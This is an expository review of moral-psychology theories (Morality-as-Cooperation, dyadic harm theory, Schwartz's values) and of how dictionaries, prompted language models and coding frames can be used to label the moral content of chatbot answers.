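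Coordination is a problem when people would all gain from acting together but don't know what the others will do. For example, hunters who need each other's help catch nothing if they turn up at different places. Conventions, leaders and badges of membership help people coordinate, and according to MAC, group loyalty comes from these solutions. Exchange is harder, because one side can take the benefit and give nothing back. People can protect themselves by cooperating only with those who cooperate in return, and in MAC, trust, gratitude, revenge and making amends are part of this strategy.

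The other four categories come from conflicts over resources such as food, territory and mates. Both sides do badly if they fight, so they may divide the resource, leave it with whoever had it first, or hold a contest in which the weaker gives way to the stronger.

| Category | Problem | Examples from the coding rules | Nearest foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Helping relatives | Caring for a frail relative, siding with family in a dispute | None |
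| Group | Coordination | Working in a team, adopting local conventions | Loyalty |
| Reciprocity | Exchange | Returning favours, paying debts, seeking revenge | Fairness, in part |
| Heroism | Contests (showing strength) | Courage in battle, enduring pain | None |
| Deference | Contests (giving way) | Obedience, etiquette, respect for elders | Authority |
| Fairness | Dividing a resource | Splitting the spoils, compromising | Fairness |
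| Property | Prior possession | Not stealing, not trespassing | None |

The 2019 study calls heroism "bravery" and deference "respect". Fairness is narrower in MAC than in MFT, because MAC counts returning a favour as reciprocity. But it includes both equal shares and shares according to effort, which the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2) separates. In a comment on the study, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment where one player did three times as much work as the other. That player thought a proportional split was fairer, while the other preferred an equal one. A MAC coder would label both opinions "fairness".

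### How a contest produces property rights

The game of hawk and dove shows how this kind of derivation works. Two animals want the same piece of food, worth 4 points. A hawk fights for it, and the loser of a fight is injured and loses 10 points. A dove displays but retreats if attacked. Two hawks each win half their fights, so they average (4 − 10)/2 = −3. Two doves split the food or take turns, so they average 2. The table shows the payoff to the first animal.

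| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Plays dove** | 0 | 2 |

Playing hawk works better than playing dove when hawks are rare, but worse when they are common. If a share p of the population plays hawk, a hawk averages 4 − 7p and a dove 2 − 2p. These are equal at p = 0.4, where everyone averages 1.2 and 16% of meetings end in a fight.

The animals do better if they all follow the rule of fighting when they had the food first and retreating when they came second. If each is first half the time, the average payoff rises to 2 and nobody fights. No animal gains by breaking the rule. A latecomer who fights gets −3 instead of 0, and a possessor who behaves like a dove gets 2 instead of 4. The rule amounts to respect for property. MAC derives heroism and deference from a similar rule, in which the stronger animal stands firm and the weaker one retreats.

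The derivation is incomplete, however, because with these payoffs the opposite rule, that the latecomer always takes the food, is just as stable. The game explains why some convention is better than fighting, but explaining why the convention favours possessors requires other facts.

The theory also doesn't explain why people call theft wrong rather than merely unwise. The psychologist Paul Bloom raised this objection in another comment on the 2019 study, pointing out that rats and dogs cooperate too but presumably have no notion of duty. Curry and colleagues reply that moral demands feel objective because other people impose them and because some things really do promote cooperation while others don't. That may explain why moral rules feel external, but traffic rules are also imposed by other people and promote cooperation, and few people feel the same way about illegal parking as they do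 about betrayal.

### The evidence from 60 societies

MAC predicts that people everywhere will regard all seven kinds of behaviour as good. To test this, Curry and colleagues used an archive of ethnographies, anthropologists' descriptions of societies they have studied. They chose 60 societies to represent the regions of the world and extracted 3,460 paragraphs that archivists had indexed under ethics or norms or that a wider search had found. Coders then recorded whether each paragraph presented each kind of behaviour as morally good, morally bad or neither.

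In the final coding, 761 paragraphs contained 962 moral judgments, and 961 were positive. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk treated respect for property as good.

The coders found approval of property in 54 of the societies, of family loyalty in 47, and of fairness in only nine. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the seven values (a correlation of 0.43), so the record is probably incomplete in many of the cases where a value was not found.

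Two authors coded all the paragraphs. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 that the first two had found relevant. Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for property and 0.47 for group loyalty, but only 0.14 for fairness, even though the two sets of fairness labels agreed on 87% of the paragraphs. The third coder had counted praise for any kind of sharing as fairness, while the authors meant the category to cover only the division of a disputed resource. The three resolved all their differences by discussion. They had disagreed about whether a value was present, but never about whether a paragraph was for or against it, so the 961 to 1 result is much more reliable than the figures for how common each value is.

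MAC also predicts that the seven concerns vary separately, so a person may care a great deal about family and little about deference. Curry and colleagues report that answers to the 42-item MAC questionnaire support this prediction. This evidence comes from the theory's proponents, though the independent study in Türkiye found that the questionnaire predicted cooperative behaviour better than the MFQ-2 did.

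### Could the coders have found a counterexample?

The study could in principle have contradicted the theory, since the coders could record a negative judgment and did so once. Some of the coding rules made this less likely. Coders counted a paragraph that merely mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. The property category covered not stealing "from your group at least", so a society that admired raids on its neighbours didn't count against the theory. There was also no code for indifference, though Curry and colleagues say they would have noticed any explicit cases and there were none.

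Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to the rest of the archive, spot-checked some of the paragraphs, and found some counterexamples. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of bravery. Another reported that the Bedouin of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. Among the Pashtun, adults encouraged children to steal from other houses and from each other, and regarded success as a sign of self-reliance. The original 60 societies included the Bedouin of Libya but none of these three groups. The Pashtun case is the most awkward for the theory because the victims apparently weren't outsiders.

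Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as competition between values, with courage outweighing property. The theory allows for this, since it holds that people condemn cooperative behaviour only when it gets in the way of some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other to rob a bank. But this can be tested only if someone says in advance which form of cooperation is larger. Otherwise, almost any exception can be explained away afterwards. It is also hard to see what larger form of cooperation a Chuuk man serves by robbing people openly.

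The more modest finding is still important. Across a broad sample of cultures, anthropologists have hardly ever described a society that generally condemns any of these seven kinds of behaviour. Bloom asked whether utilitarians, who give family ties no special weight, or anarchists, who reject deference, would refute the theory. Curry and colleagues call them outliers, which is a reasonable answer when the claim is about whole societies.

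### A dictionary for the other societies

Alfano and colleagues made a word list, the Morality-as-Cooperation Dictionary (MAC-D), to cover the rest of the archive without reading it all. They and five other colleagues who knew the theory first suggested 371 words and phrases for upholding the seven values and 148 for violating them. They then expanded the lists with WordNet, a database that links English words to synonyms, opposites and related terms. This added many irrelevant terms, such as synonyms for "member" in the sense of male genitals. Two of the paper's authors therefore judged the relevance of more than 4,000 candidates, with a kappa of 0.70 for the virtue lists and 0.65 for the vice lists.

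The finished dictionary has a virtue list and a vice list for each category, with 3,053 entries in all. "Give-and-take" is a reciprocity virtue, "deadbeat dad" a family vice and "sore loser" a deference vice. Some odd entries remain, such as "paternoster" (the Lord's Prayer), which is on the family-virtue list, presumably because it starts like "paternal".

MAC-D's virtue list for group loyalty has 477 entries, and its virtue list for fairness has 123. Alfano and colleagues warn that, because of such differences, scores for different categories can't be compared directly. A researcher can use the dictionary to compare how much fairness language two chatbots use, but not to determine whether a chatbot emphasizes group loyalty more than fairness.

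They applied MAC-D to 9,653 paragraphs from 256 societies and tested how well its scores predicted the hand-coded labels they already had for 2,436 of them. Each category's own word list predicted it best, and the predictions were right about 80% of the time. However, human coders had found family in 138 paragraphs, so a program that never assigned that label would have been right 94% of the time. The dictionary method caught 110 of the 138 but wrongly flagged 469 others, so fewer than one in five of its family labels was correct.

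False alarms add up if one flagged paragraph is enough to count a society as having a value. About 20% of the paragraphs without family values were flagged as having them, so a society with ten such paragraphs has about a 90% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.9), assuming that the errors are independent. The table shows the percentage of societies in which each method found each value.

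| Category | 60 societies, by hand | The same 60, by dictionary | The other 196, by dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Heroism | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Deference | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

The figure for heroism rises partly because MAC-D defines it more broadly, counting generosity as well as bravery. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the dictionary overestimates. They argue that its scores, and so presumably its errors, are similar in both groups of societies, which would make the true frequencies similar too. That is plausible, but confirming it would require hand-coding a sample from the other 196 societies. The dictionary also gives the same score to "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad", so the larger study can suggest how widely people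 talk about these kinds of behaviour but can't test MAC's central prediction, that people approve of them.

### Crowd labels, prompts and rare categories

Alfano and colleagues suggested making an extended dictionary by the method used for the crowd-sourced eMFD. Malik, Youk and colleagues did so in 2025 in *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, using annotations they crowd-sourced through a web platform, the Moral Narrative Analyzer. The classifier CHARM takes its cooperation scores from the eMACD.

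The team that built the eMACD compared it with earlier dictionaries, including the eMFD, in ten validation analyses. The texts included news, journal entries, presidential speeches, social media posts and films, and the eMACD did better "in most cases". A team's tests of its own product usually call for some caution, but this team included all three makers of MAC-D and two makers of the eMFD, so several members also had a stake in the dictionaries that did worse. Even a clear advantage for the eMACD wouldn't establish that MAC is the better theory, because a dictionary can also perform better by having better annotations or a more useful vocabulary.

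Chen and colleagues tried their MoVa prompt on the 2,436 hand-coded paragraphs, asking GPT-4o-mini for all seven labels at once. Every category except family is rare in these texts, and fairness occurs in just seven paragraphs, so they counted only the top-scoring 5% of paragraphs (about 122) as positive for each category.

This cut-off limits the F1 score that any coder can reach. A coder that ranked all seven fairness paragraphs at the top would still have 115 false positives, which gives a precision of 7/122 and an F1 of 0.11. For each category, the table gives the highest possible F1, the accuracy of a program that never assigns the label, and MAC-D's kappa in the original check.

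| Category | True cases | Accuracy of never assigning it | MAC-D's kappa | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 138 | 94.3% | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Heroism | 83 | 96.6% | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Deference | 82 | 96.6% | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Group | 72 | 97.0% | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 97.0% | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Property | 57 | 97.7% | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Fairness | 7 | 99.7% | 0.08 | 0.11 |

F1 scores under this rule are useful for comparing two coders on the same category, but almost useless for comparing categories, such as fairness and family. When the coders were compared within each category, the prompt with definitions did best in four categories, the plain prompt in two and MAC-D in one. Adding definitions had not significantly improved coding of the moral foundations. To explain the difference, Chen and colleagues suggest that the MAC concepts are more complex, or that language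 models have seen less text about them.

AUC has no such ceiling, but it can make a coder look more accurate than it is when a category is rare. The prompt with definitions reached an AUC of 0.96 for fairness, so the average fairness paragraph scored above 96% of the 2,429 others but below about 97 of them. There were also only seven true cases, and moving one from the top of the ranking to the middle would have lowered the AUC by about 0.07. For family, MAC-D had the better AUC, 0.89 against 0.85, perhaps because words such as "mother" and "brother" are easy to list.

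A few doubtful human labels can also change the result for a rare category. For example, one paragraph describes how the Laplanders keep the marriage tie sacred. The human coders did not label it as family, but the prompt did, which seems reasonable.

These paragraphs are also very different from chatbot answers, because in them anthropologists describe other people's morals, while a chatbot usually recommends something to the person asking. A hand-labeled sample of model outputs would be a better test if it had enough cases of the rare categories, which a researcher could ensure by including questions about dividing things up.

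### What the seven categories leave out

Curry and colleagues leave out purity because avoiding disease and dirt has no obvious connection with cooperation. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a review, criticizes the theory for neglecting disgust. Bloom goes further, arguing that people everywhere moralize sex and the treatment of the dead, and that nobody who is outraged by a man having sex with a pig is upset that the man is a bad cooperator.

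In their reply, Curry and colleagues accept that sexual morality is poorly understood, but they explain much of it in terms of cooperation. They argue that incest harms relatives, adultery breaks an exchange of commitments, and pursuing someone else's partner resembles theft. On this view, people moralize disgust when avoiding something protects others, as with the disposal of corpses. These explanations are plausible enough, but their explanation of bestiality, that it suggests an inability to attract a mate, is much less so. It might account for ridicule, but hardly for outrage. By the same reasoning, a coder would have to classify a man's having sex with a frozen chicken as a vice in the heroism category.

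Smith and Kurzban offer a harder case, the ban on selling kidneys. The ban prevents exchanges that would benefit both sides, and they argue that its real basis is the idea that the human body is sacred. Curry and colleagues answer that moral rules are strategies that can fail on new problems such as organ transplants. This could be true, but it again protects the theory from a case that seems to count against it.

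For coding, the lack of a care category matters more than the lack of a purity category. Curry and colleagues regard "care" as too general a term, because helping a child, helping a friend and helping a trading partner solve different problems. They also deny that harm is a separate category, because people condemn unprovoked violence but approve of punishment and self-defence. Their coders found much praise for generosity in the ethnographies but often couldn't classify it, because it was unclear whether the recipients were relatives, friends or people in general.

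A chatbot's advice is often vague in the same way. In the answer to the hospital clerk, the rules against talking to the press count as deference and the team counts as group loyalty, but the reason for going to the reporter is that patients could be hurt. The patients aren't the clerk's relatives or teammates, and the answer doesn't mention an exchange. Curry and colleagues discuss an employee who disobeys her boss to report a crime, and they hold that people approve because her disobedience serves a larger cooperative outcome, but that isn't one of the seven labels. A MAC coder would record deference and group loyalty, which the answer overrides, and miss the concern for patients that is its reason for going to the reporter.

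MAC can still code help for strangers by the qualities of the helper. Risking your life for a stranger counts as heroism, and generosity also counts as heroism in MAC-D. But no category covers an appeal to the stranger's suffering. Moral concern for animals is even harder to code. If a model advises a user to report a neighbour who is starving a dog, the natural label is care, and MAC has only strained alternatives, such as treating the dog as family. Curry and colleagues interpret the Indian taboo on killing cows in a similar way, suggesting that people may see cows as family, as symbols of the group, as deserving gratitude or as signs of wealth. One of these explanations may well be right, but four coders could each choose a different one.

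Other gaps are less deliberate. Curry and colleagues list honesty, hard work, chastity, hospitality and duties to gods among the moral matters they found in the ethnographies but have yet to explain. Only 22% of the paragraphs they collected contained a judgment about any of the seven values. The rest may contain many moral judgments of other kinds, or none, and the study wasn't designed to test this. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether current theories cover the moral concerns of non-Western societies, so it takes the opposite approach and looks for categories in traditional lists of acts that bring divine punishment.

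### Mixed cases

MAC treats many familiar virtues as combinations of the basic seven, and Alfano and colleagues call these combinations "moral molecules". For example, filial piety is family plus deference, and honour, where it demands revenge for an insult, is reciprocity plus heroism. A multi-label coder can assign both labels in such cases, so it needs no new categories.

The hand-coded paragraphs provide some support for this. Chen and colleagues measured how often labels occurred together, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means two labels always coincide. Family and deference had the strongest association, at 0.28. Reciprocity and heroism reached only 0.13, less than the 0.24 for group and property, which don't form any obvious virtue.

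But values also occur together when they conflict. Alfano and colleagues quote an account of Greek shepherds who owed gratitude for any favour but lost prestige by admitting the debt. A coder would label this reciprocity and heroism, just like honour, although here the two values conflict. Many questions people ask chatbots are dilemmas, so pairs of labels in model answers will often reflect a conflict. The coder can distinguish conflicts from combinations by marking whether the advice follows or overrides each labelled value.

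## The harm-based dyadic account

The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues put suffering at the core of morality, whereas morality-as-cooperation (MAC) has no category for the suffering of a stranger. In their theory, dyadic morality, people judge an act wrong to the extent that they see an agent harming a vulnerable victim. The agent and the victim, called the patient, form the "dyad". Gray and his colleagues treat loyalty, authority and sanctity as useful names for kinds of moral concern rather than as separate mechanisms in the mind.

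### Agent, damage and patient

Gray, Young and Waytz stated the theory boldly in 2012, writing that "all morality is understood through the lens of harm". In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2018) admit that the early claims went beyond the evidence and give a fuller version. They open with the example of a man who intentionally "gished" a little girl, who cried. More than 80% of people intuitively judge acts like this immoral, even though the verb is made up. They seem to be reacting to the structure of the sentence, in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable patient.

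A landslide damages people but has no agent, so it isn't immoral. An agent needs a mind that can plan and intend, and a patient needs a mind that can feel. Adults have both capacities, while people see puppies as mostly able to feel and God or Google as mostly able to plan. The theory predicts the harshest judgments when the agent, damage and patient are all obvious, as when a chief executive hits a two-year-old in the face, and mild judgments when all three are faint, as when a one-year-old squashes an ant.

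Harm in this sense is whatever the observer perceives. Schein and Gray describe two turkey farmers, one of whom sees nothing harmful or wrong in keeping birds in tiny cages, while the other believes his birds have a rich mental life and hates hurting them. Harm is also a matter of degree. When people had to classify acts quickly, they recognized murder as harmful in about 600 milliseconds, lying in about 800 and gossip in about 850. Their times for classifying the same acts as immoral rose in a similar way.

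Norm violation and negative feeling also contribute to a moral judgment. Spitting in your own soup before eating it involves both but lacks the force of a moral offence, which the theory explains by the fact that it harms nobody. Gray, MacCormack and colleagues (2022), in *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, later divided negative feeling into gut arousal and appraisals, such as how disgusting an act seems.

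### Wrongs without a victim

Haidt and others had used acts with no obvious victim to argue that harm is only one of several bases of morality. In an unpublished study from 2000, they told people about a brother and sister who have loving, consensual sex in secret. Participants called it wrong even after the experimenter assured them it was harmless, but struggled to explain why. Haidt's team called this "moral dumbfounding".

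Schein and Gray reply that declaring an act harmless doesn't make participants see it that way. In a 1993 study of adults in Philadelphia and Brazil, led by Haidt himself, 59% named someone whom consensual incest would hurt, 45% called it universally wrong and 64% wanted it punished. The figures are fairly close, as the theory predicts, but at least 5% must have wanted punishment without naming a victim. When Royzman and colleagues repeated the dumbfounding study in 2015, they asked participants whether they believed the story and found that people rejected the premise that nothing bad would follow.

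In 2014, Gray, Schein and Ward tested whether people invent victims to justify a verdict they have already reached. Their examples were murder, taking the bus, and supposedly harmless offences such as rubbing faeces on a Bible. They told half of the participants to think carefully and gave the other half very little time. The hurried group perceived more harm, but it should have perceived less if people invented victims through careful self-justification.

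"Dyadic completion" is the theory's term for this filling-in of a missing victim. When an act seems wrong, people come to see it as harmful, and the perceived harm makes it seem more wrong. This weakens much of the theory's own evidence, because ratings of harm and wrongness will correlate even for people who first judged the act wrong out of disgust.

An experiment with made-up verbs avoids the problem because people have no prior opinion of an act like "gishing." People condemned John more if he "gished Mary" than if he just "gished," more if he did it on purpose, and more if Mary cried than if she laughed. The experiment supports the claim that perceived harm can cause condemnation, which Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) also accepts, but it can't establish that condemnation requires harm.

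A study of seven-year-olds supports both sides. When children heard that an arbitrary act, such as covering one's head with sticks, was harmful, they judged it wrong, and they still did three months later. But children who heard that such acts were "just wrong" also linked them to harm, so for them the moral judgment apparently came before the link to harm.

### Are purity scenarios just weird?

Several experiments had suggested that people judge purity violations by different rules than harm violations. Young and Saxe found in 2011 that whether an act was accidental affects people's judgments of incest less than their judgments of killing. In *Impure, or just weird?* (2015), Gray and Keeney objected that the usual scenarios differ in more than purity. The harm scenarios describe familiar and serious wrongs, while the purity scenarios involve things like rolling around in urine or selling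 one's soul, which are weirder and less severe.

Severity alone could produce the result for incest. Suppose doing something by accident halves its wrongness, whatever the act. On a ten-point scale, killing might drop from 8 to 4 and incest from 4 to 2. The drop is twice as large for killing, so intention seems to matter twice as much there, although people are applying the same rule to both acts.

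Gray and Keeney collected ratings of the standard scenarios and compared these scenarios with impure acts that participants had suggested themselves, such as prostitution. By Schein and Gray's account, the results were as follows:

- Judgments of harm and purity correlated at more than 0.87.
- Perceived harm predicted how strongly people condemned the standard purity scenarios, with a correlation of 0.70, or about half of the variation.
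- The apparent differences between harm and purity disappeared when the participants' own examples replaced the bizarre ones.

The last result is the most persuasive. The high correlation is less persuasive because severity could also explain it. People will probably rate a grave offence high on any negative scale and a trivial one low, so ratings of harm and impurity could correlate strongly even if people distinguish the two. A better test would compare acts that are equally severe and equally weird.

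Graham's reply, *Explaining Away Differences in Moral Judgment*, allows for both similarities and differences between kinds of moral judgment. Gray and Keeney responded that they had disconfirmed MFT "on its own terms". Schein and Gray explain in *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, that this means the studies used scenarios, definitions and theory from MFT's own researchers. They also complain that a theory that expects both similarities and differences can never be wrong. That is a fair criticism of the general statement, but Graham's position becomes testable once someone names a particular difference that should remain when weirdness and severity are equal.

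Rottman and Young (2019) propose such a difference. They found that people judge harmful acts such as violence much more severely when the acts are larger or more frequent, but that judgments of sacrilege or deviant sex depend much less on size and frequency. Weirdness might still explain some of this, if a bizarre act is as shocking the first time as the fifth. Researchers could test this by varying the size and frequency of bizarre harmful acts. They could also ask people how harmful each variation seems, since the dyadic account still holds if people see little extra harm in a second sacrilege.

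The same argument arose over genetically modified food. Scott, Inbar and Rozin reported in 2016 that most opponents reject it absolutely, whatever its consequences. Gray and Schein's *No absolutism here* (2016) used the same data and found that perceived harm predicted opposition better than disgust did, even among the absolutists. Schein and Gray say that harm explained 30 times as much of the variation as disgust. Scott, Inbar and Rozin objected to the statistical model and put the figure for perceived risk at 5.4 times. Harm is the stronger predictor by either estimate, but genetically modified food is a poor test of purity, because many opponents fear ordinary harm to health and the environment. Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues make a similar case for health in *Health Behaviors are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (2025).

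These disputes affect studies that give moral vignettes to language models. If a model rates sanctity violations as less wrong than care violations, it may give less weight to sanctity, or the sanctity vignettes may describe milder acts. A researcher could collect human ratings of severity and weirdness for each vignette and compare only sanctity and care vignettes that match on both.

### Has "harm" been stretched too far?

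In a post for SPSP, Haidt, Graham and Peter Ditto accuse Gray's team of advertising the theory that all morality comes down to harm, but testing the theory that harm is "central", meaning more common or more important than other concerns, which few psychologists deny. They also say the team caricatures MFT by treating each foundation as working in complete isolation, so that any sign of harm in a purity judgment counts as a refutation.

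The conditions that Schein and Gray set for falsifying their theory bear out the first complaint. One can write the dispute as an equation:

wrongness = b₁ × norm violation + b₂ × negative feeling + b₃ × perceived harm + b₄ × perceived impurity

They say the theory would be false if perceived harm had no causal effect once norms and feelings were controlled for, that is, if b₃ were zero. But MFT also predicts that b₃ is above zero. The two theories differ over b₄, which should be zero if purity matters only through harm. Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014), in *Purity matters more than harm in moral judgments of suicide*, argue that b₄ is not zero in at least one important case.

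How widely one defines harm also matters. In one of the dyadic studies, 100 people wrote down the first morally wrong act that came to mind, and more than 90% of the answers counted as harm. These included stealing and adultery, which a coder using MFT might well have coded as fairness and loyalty violations. The theory also allows for harm to souls, the social order and even values. If purity can be the victim, every violation of purity has a victim by definition. Schein and Gray acknowledge that this part of the theory is untested. A real test would require participants to identify the victim and the damage without relying on their judgment that the act was wrong.

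A different problem comes from a Chinese study whose participants rated refusing to give an elderly person a bus seat as more immoral than murdering that person. Schein and Gray plausibly suspect that the question measured politeness. Anyone who asks a language model about "immorality" in several languages should check whether the question measures politeness in any of them.

Haidt, Graham and Ditto accept dyadic completion and agree that judgments of harm are more common than judgments based on any other foundation, certainly in the West. Schein and Gray, meanwhile, argue that explaining opposition to deviant sex by "purity" is circular if purity just means moral concern about sex and religion. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, by Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, is devoted to the category. The evidence so far better supports the claim that harm is the most important ingredient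 of moral judgment than the claim that it is the only one.

### Who counts as vulnerable

If liberals and conservatives both judge by harm, they must disagree about who gets hurt. In one study, Schein and Gray asked people to compare disloyal acts, such as burning the national flag in private, with unfair ones, such as secretly pledging to hire only people of one's own race. Conservatives saw the disloyal acts as both more wrong and more harmful.

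Haidt, Graham and Ditto point out that the studies in this series had only 79 to 111 participants each and counted moderates as conservatives. With 100 people in two equal groups, a difference must be about 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so a study of that size would miss a true difference of 0.4 about half the time. The failure to find many political differences is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

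More recent work measures beliefs about vulnerability directly. A paper by Jake Womick, Emily Kubin and Gray sorts possible victims into four clusters: the Environment, the Othered, the Powerful and the Divine (abstract quoted in *Who is a victim?*, Marginal Revolution, 2026). Liberals tend to divide the world into vulnerable groups and invulnerable oppressors. Conservatives play down differences between groups and see vulnerability as more individual and more evenly spread. Experimentally changing these assumptions changes moral judgments, so they are probably a cause of moral disagreement and not just a way of expressing it.

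Womick and colleagues conclude that moral disagreement reflects different understandings of harm, not different foundations. Their rejection of different foundations is harder to justify, because a belief that the divine is vulnerable may be part of what MFT means by sanctity, and there still needs to be an explanation of why conservatives and liberals see different victims.

The idea is useful for coding whichever theory is right. Suppose two chatbots answer questions about policing, and both appeal to care in 60% of their answers, but one usually expresses concern for officers and the other for suspects. Foundation labels would give them the same profile, while recording the patients would show the difference.

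### A coding frame

Schein and Gray recommend asking participants about each part of the dyad separately: how much the agent intended, how much the patient suffered, and how capable each is of intending or suffering. A coder can ask similar questions about a text.

1. Find the act that the text judges. It may be a failure to act, and one answer may judge several acts.
2. Record who does it.
3. Record who suffers from it, and copy the words that identify them. If the text mentions nobody, write "none". If it says that nobody suffers, write "denied".
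4. Rate the damage from 0 (none) to 3 (death or lasting injury).
5. Rate the intention from 0 (pure accident) to 3 (the agent wants the damage). Carelessness, or damage that the agent foresees but doesn't want, gets a 1.
6. Rate how vulnerable the text makes the patient appear, from 0 to 3.
7. Mark whether this harm decides the advice or the text overrides it.

The answer to the hospital clerk contains two possible harms. The ratings below are one coder's plausible choices.

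| | Going to the reporter | Staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The clerk | The clerk |
| Patient | "your team" | "patients" |
| Damage | 1 (feeling betrayed) | 2 (getting hurt) |
| Intention | 1 | 1 |
| Vulnerability | 1 | 3 |
| Role in the advice | Overridden | Decisive |

The frame captures the concern for patients that the MAC categories missed. It would also cover a neighbour who starves a dog, without treating the dog as family. But the hospital that hid the infections doesn't appear in the table because the answer never mentions it as an agent, so a coder who wants to include it has to read the question too.

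The theory doesn't include a formula for combining the ratings. Adding them gives 3 for going to the reporter and 6 for staying silent, while multiplying them gives 1 and 6. Multiplication fits the theory better, because a landslide that kills children has no intention behind it and should score zero as a moral wrong. Addition could give it 6, the same as the clerk's silence. But multiplication magnifies small disagreements between coders, so reporting the separate ratings along with any total is safer.

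Dyadic completion poses a risk for this frame. If people fill in victims for acts they disapprove of, coders will too, and so may a language model that has learned from human writing. Coders therefore copy the words that identify the patient. If a model writes "It is wrong, even though nobody is harmed" about the man and the frozen chicken, the coder must write "denied" and not add the man's future partners as victims.

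For that sentence, the frame records that the text condemns a victimless act but not why, so the coder still needs a label such as sanctity. Similarly, an answer that condemns cheating a colleague and one that condemns abandoning a colleague may have the same agent, patient and ratings, although the first is about fairness and the second about loyalty. The frame therefore works better alongside foundation labels than in place of them.

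It also measures the harm that a text expresses, whereas the theory is about harm that people perceive intuitively. Schein and Gray compare studying moral thought through the language of politicians or tweets to studying the musical mind through the pages of *Rolling Stone*. A chatbot's polished answer is at least as far from a gut reaction as a politician's words or a tweet.

### What grammatical analysis can extract

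The eMFD's software can do some of this work. Its agent-and-target mode records who did what to whom and averages the moral weights of the dictionary words linked to each name. When its developers tried it on news about Donald Trump, the most frequent moral words with Trump as the agent were "promised", "vowed", "threatened" and "pledged". With Trump as the target, they included "support", "criticized" and "attacked".

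A target in this software is someone on the receiving end of a moral word. This is much broader than a patient in the dyadic sense, since "support" doesn't harm its target and criticism may be deserved. Grammatical and moral roles also differ in other ways, as the table shows.

| Sentence | Grammatical subject | Grammatical object | Moral agent | Moral patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse injured the child. | Nurse | Child | Nurse | Child |
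| The child suffered from the nurse's mistake. | Child | None | Nurse | Child |
| The board condemned the surgeon. | Board | Surgeon | Probably the surgeon | Not stated |
| Patients could be hurt if you stay silent. | Patients; you | None | You | Patients |

A good parser can label "patients" in the last sentence as receiving the action, but it finds no agent for "hurt" and has no way to count staying silent as an act. The eMFD's software would also miss most of the people in chatbot answers, because they appear as "you", "your team" or "patients" rather than by name. A researcher could adapt it to accept pronouns and ordinary nouns, but the ratings would still be a problem. Adverbs such as "deliberately" give some indication of intention, but judging vulnerability usually requires knowing what a toddler or a hospital patient is like.

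A prompted language model can use that kind of knowledge, so it is more promising for coding the full frame. Researchers should report its agreement with human coders separately for the patient, the damage, the intention and the vulnerability.

### The missing measure

There appears to be no validated text measure of harm in the dyadic sense, and no study of whether perceived harm explains the moral judgments of language models. The care scores from moral foundations dictionaries can't substitute for such a measure because they record words about harm without linking an agent to a patient.

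A researcher could start with the made-up verbs, inventing new ones that the model can't have met in training, and vary whether the act is deliberate, whether it has a target, and whether the target cries or laughs. If the model's ratings of wrongness rise as people's do, it has at least learned the pattern that the theory describes. The researcher could then vary who the target is. If the model rates blicking a refugee as worse than blicking a banker, with everything else the same, its ratings reveal an assumption about who is vulnerable.

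To test whether harm alone explains moral judgments, the researcher would also need familiar acts, each rated for harm, impurity, weirdness and severity. The model should rate wrongness and harm in separate conversations, since otherwise it may make its second answer consistent with its first.

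## Other value lists used on model outputs

Much of what a chatbot writes has little to do with right and wrong. A chatbot helping with a job application may stress ambition, accuracy and a clear layout, but the moral foundations and their two rivals have no labels for these. Researchers who want wider coverage can use Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, or a list of values extracted from models' own text. The philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules cover only morality, and coders apply them to actions rather than wording.

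### Schwartz's ten basic values

Schwartz's theory describes the things people want from life, whether or not those things are moral. The table lists its ten values in their order around a circle, where neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. The matches with the moral foundations are approximate.

| Value | What someone who holds it wants | Nearest foundation |
|---|---|---|
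| Self-direction | To form their own ideas and act freely | Liberty |
| Stimulation | Excitement and new experiences | None |
| Hedonism | To enjoy life's pleasures | None |
| Achievement | Success | None |
| Power | Wealth and authority over others | None |
| Security | Safety for themselves and society | None |
| Conformity | To obey rules and not upset people | Authority |
| Tradition | To keep cultural, family or religious practices | Authority, sanctity |
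| Benevolence | To look after people close to them and be dependable | Care, loyalty |
| Universalism | Justice for everyone, tolerance, protection of nature | Care, fairness |

*Schwartz Value Theory* reduces the circle of values to two main conflicts. Power, achievement and hedonism oppose benevolence and universalism, while self-direction and stimulation oppose security, conformity and tradition. Schwartz (2022) considers some conflicts between individual values, such as power and universalism, to be nearly universal.

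Under Schwartz's scheme, the answer to the hospital clerk would get three labels: conformity for the hospital's rules, benevolence for the team and universalism for the patients. The scheme separates concern for strangers from concern for people close to us, which a single care label doesn't do.

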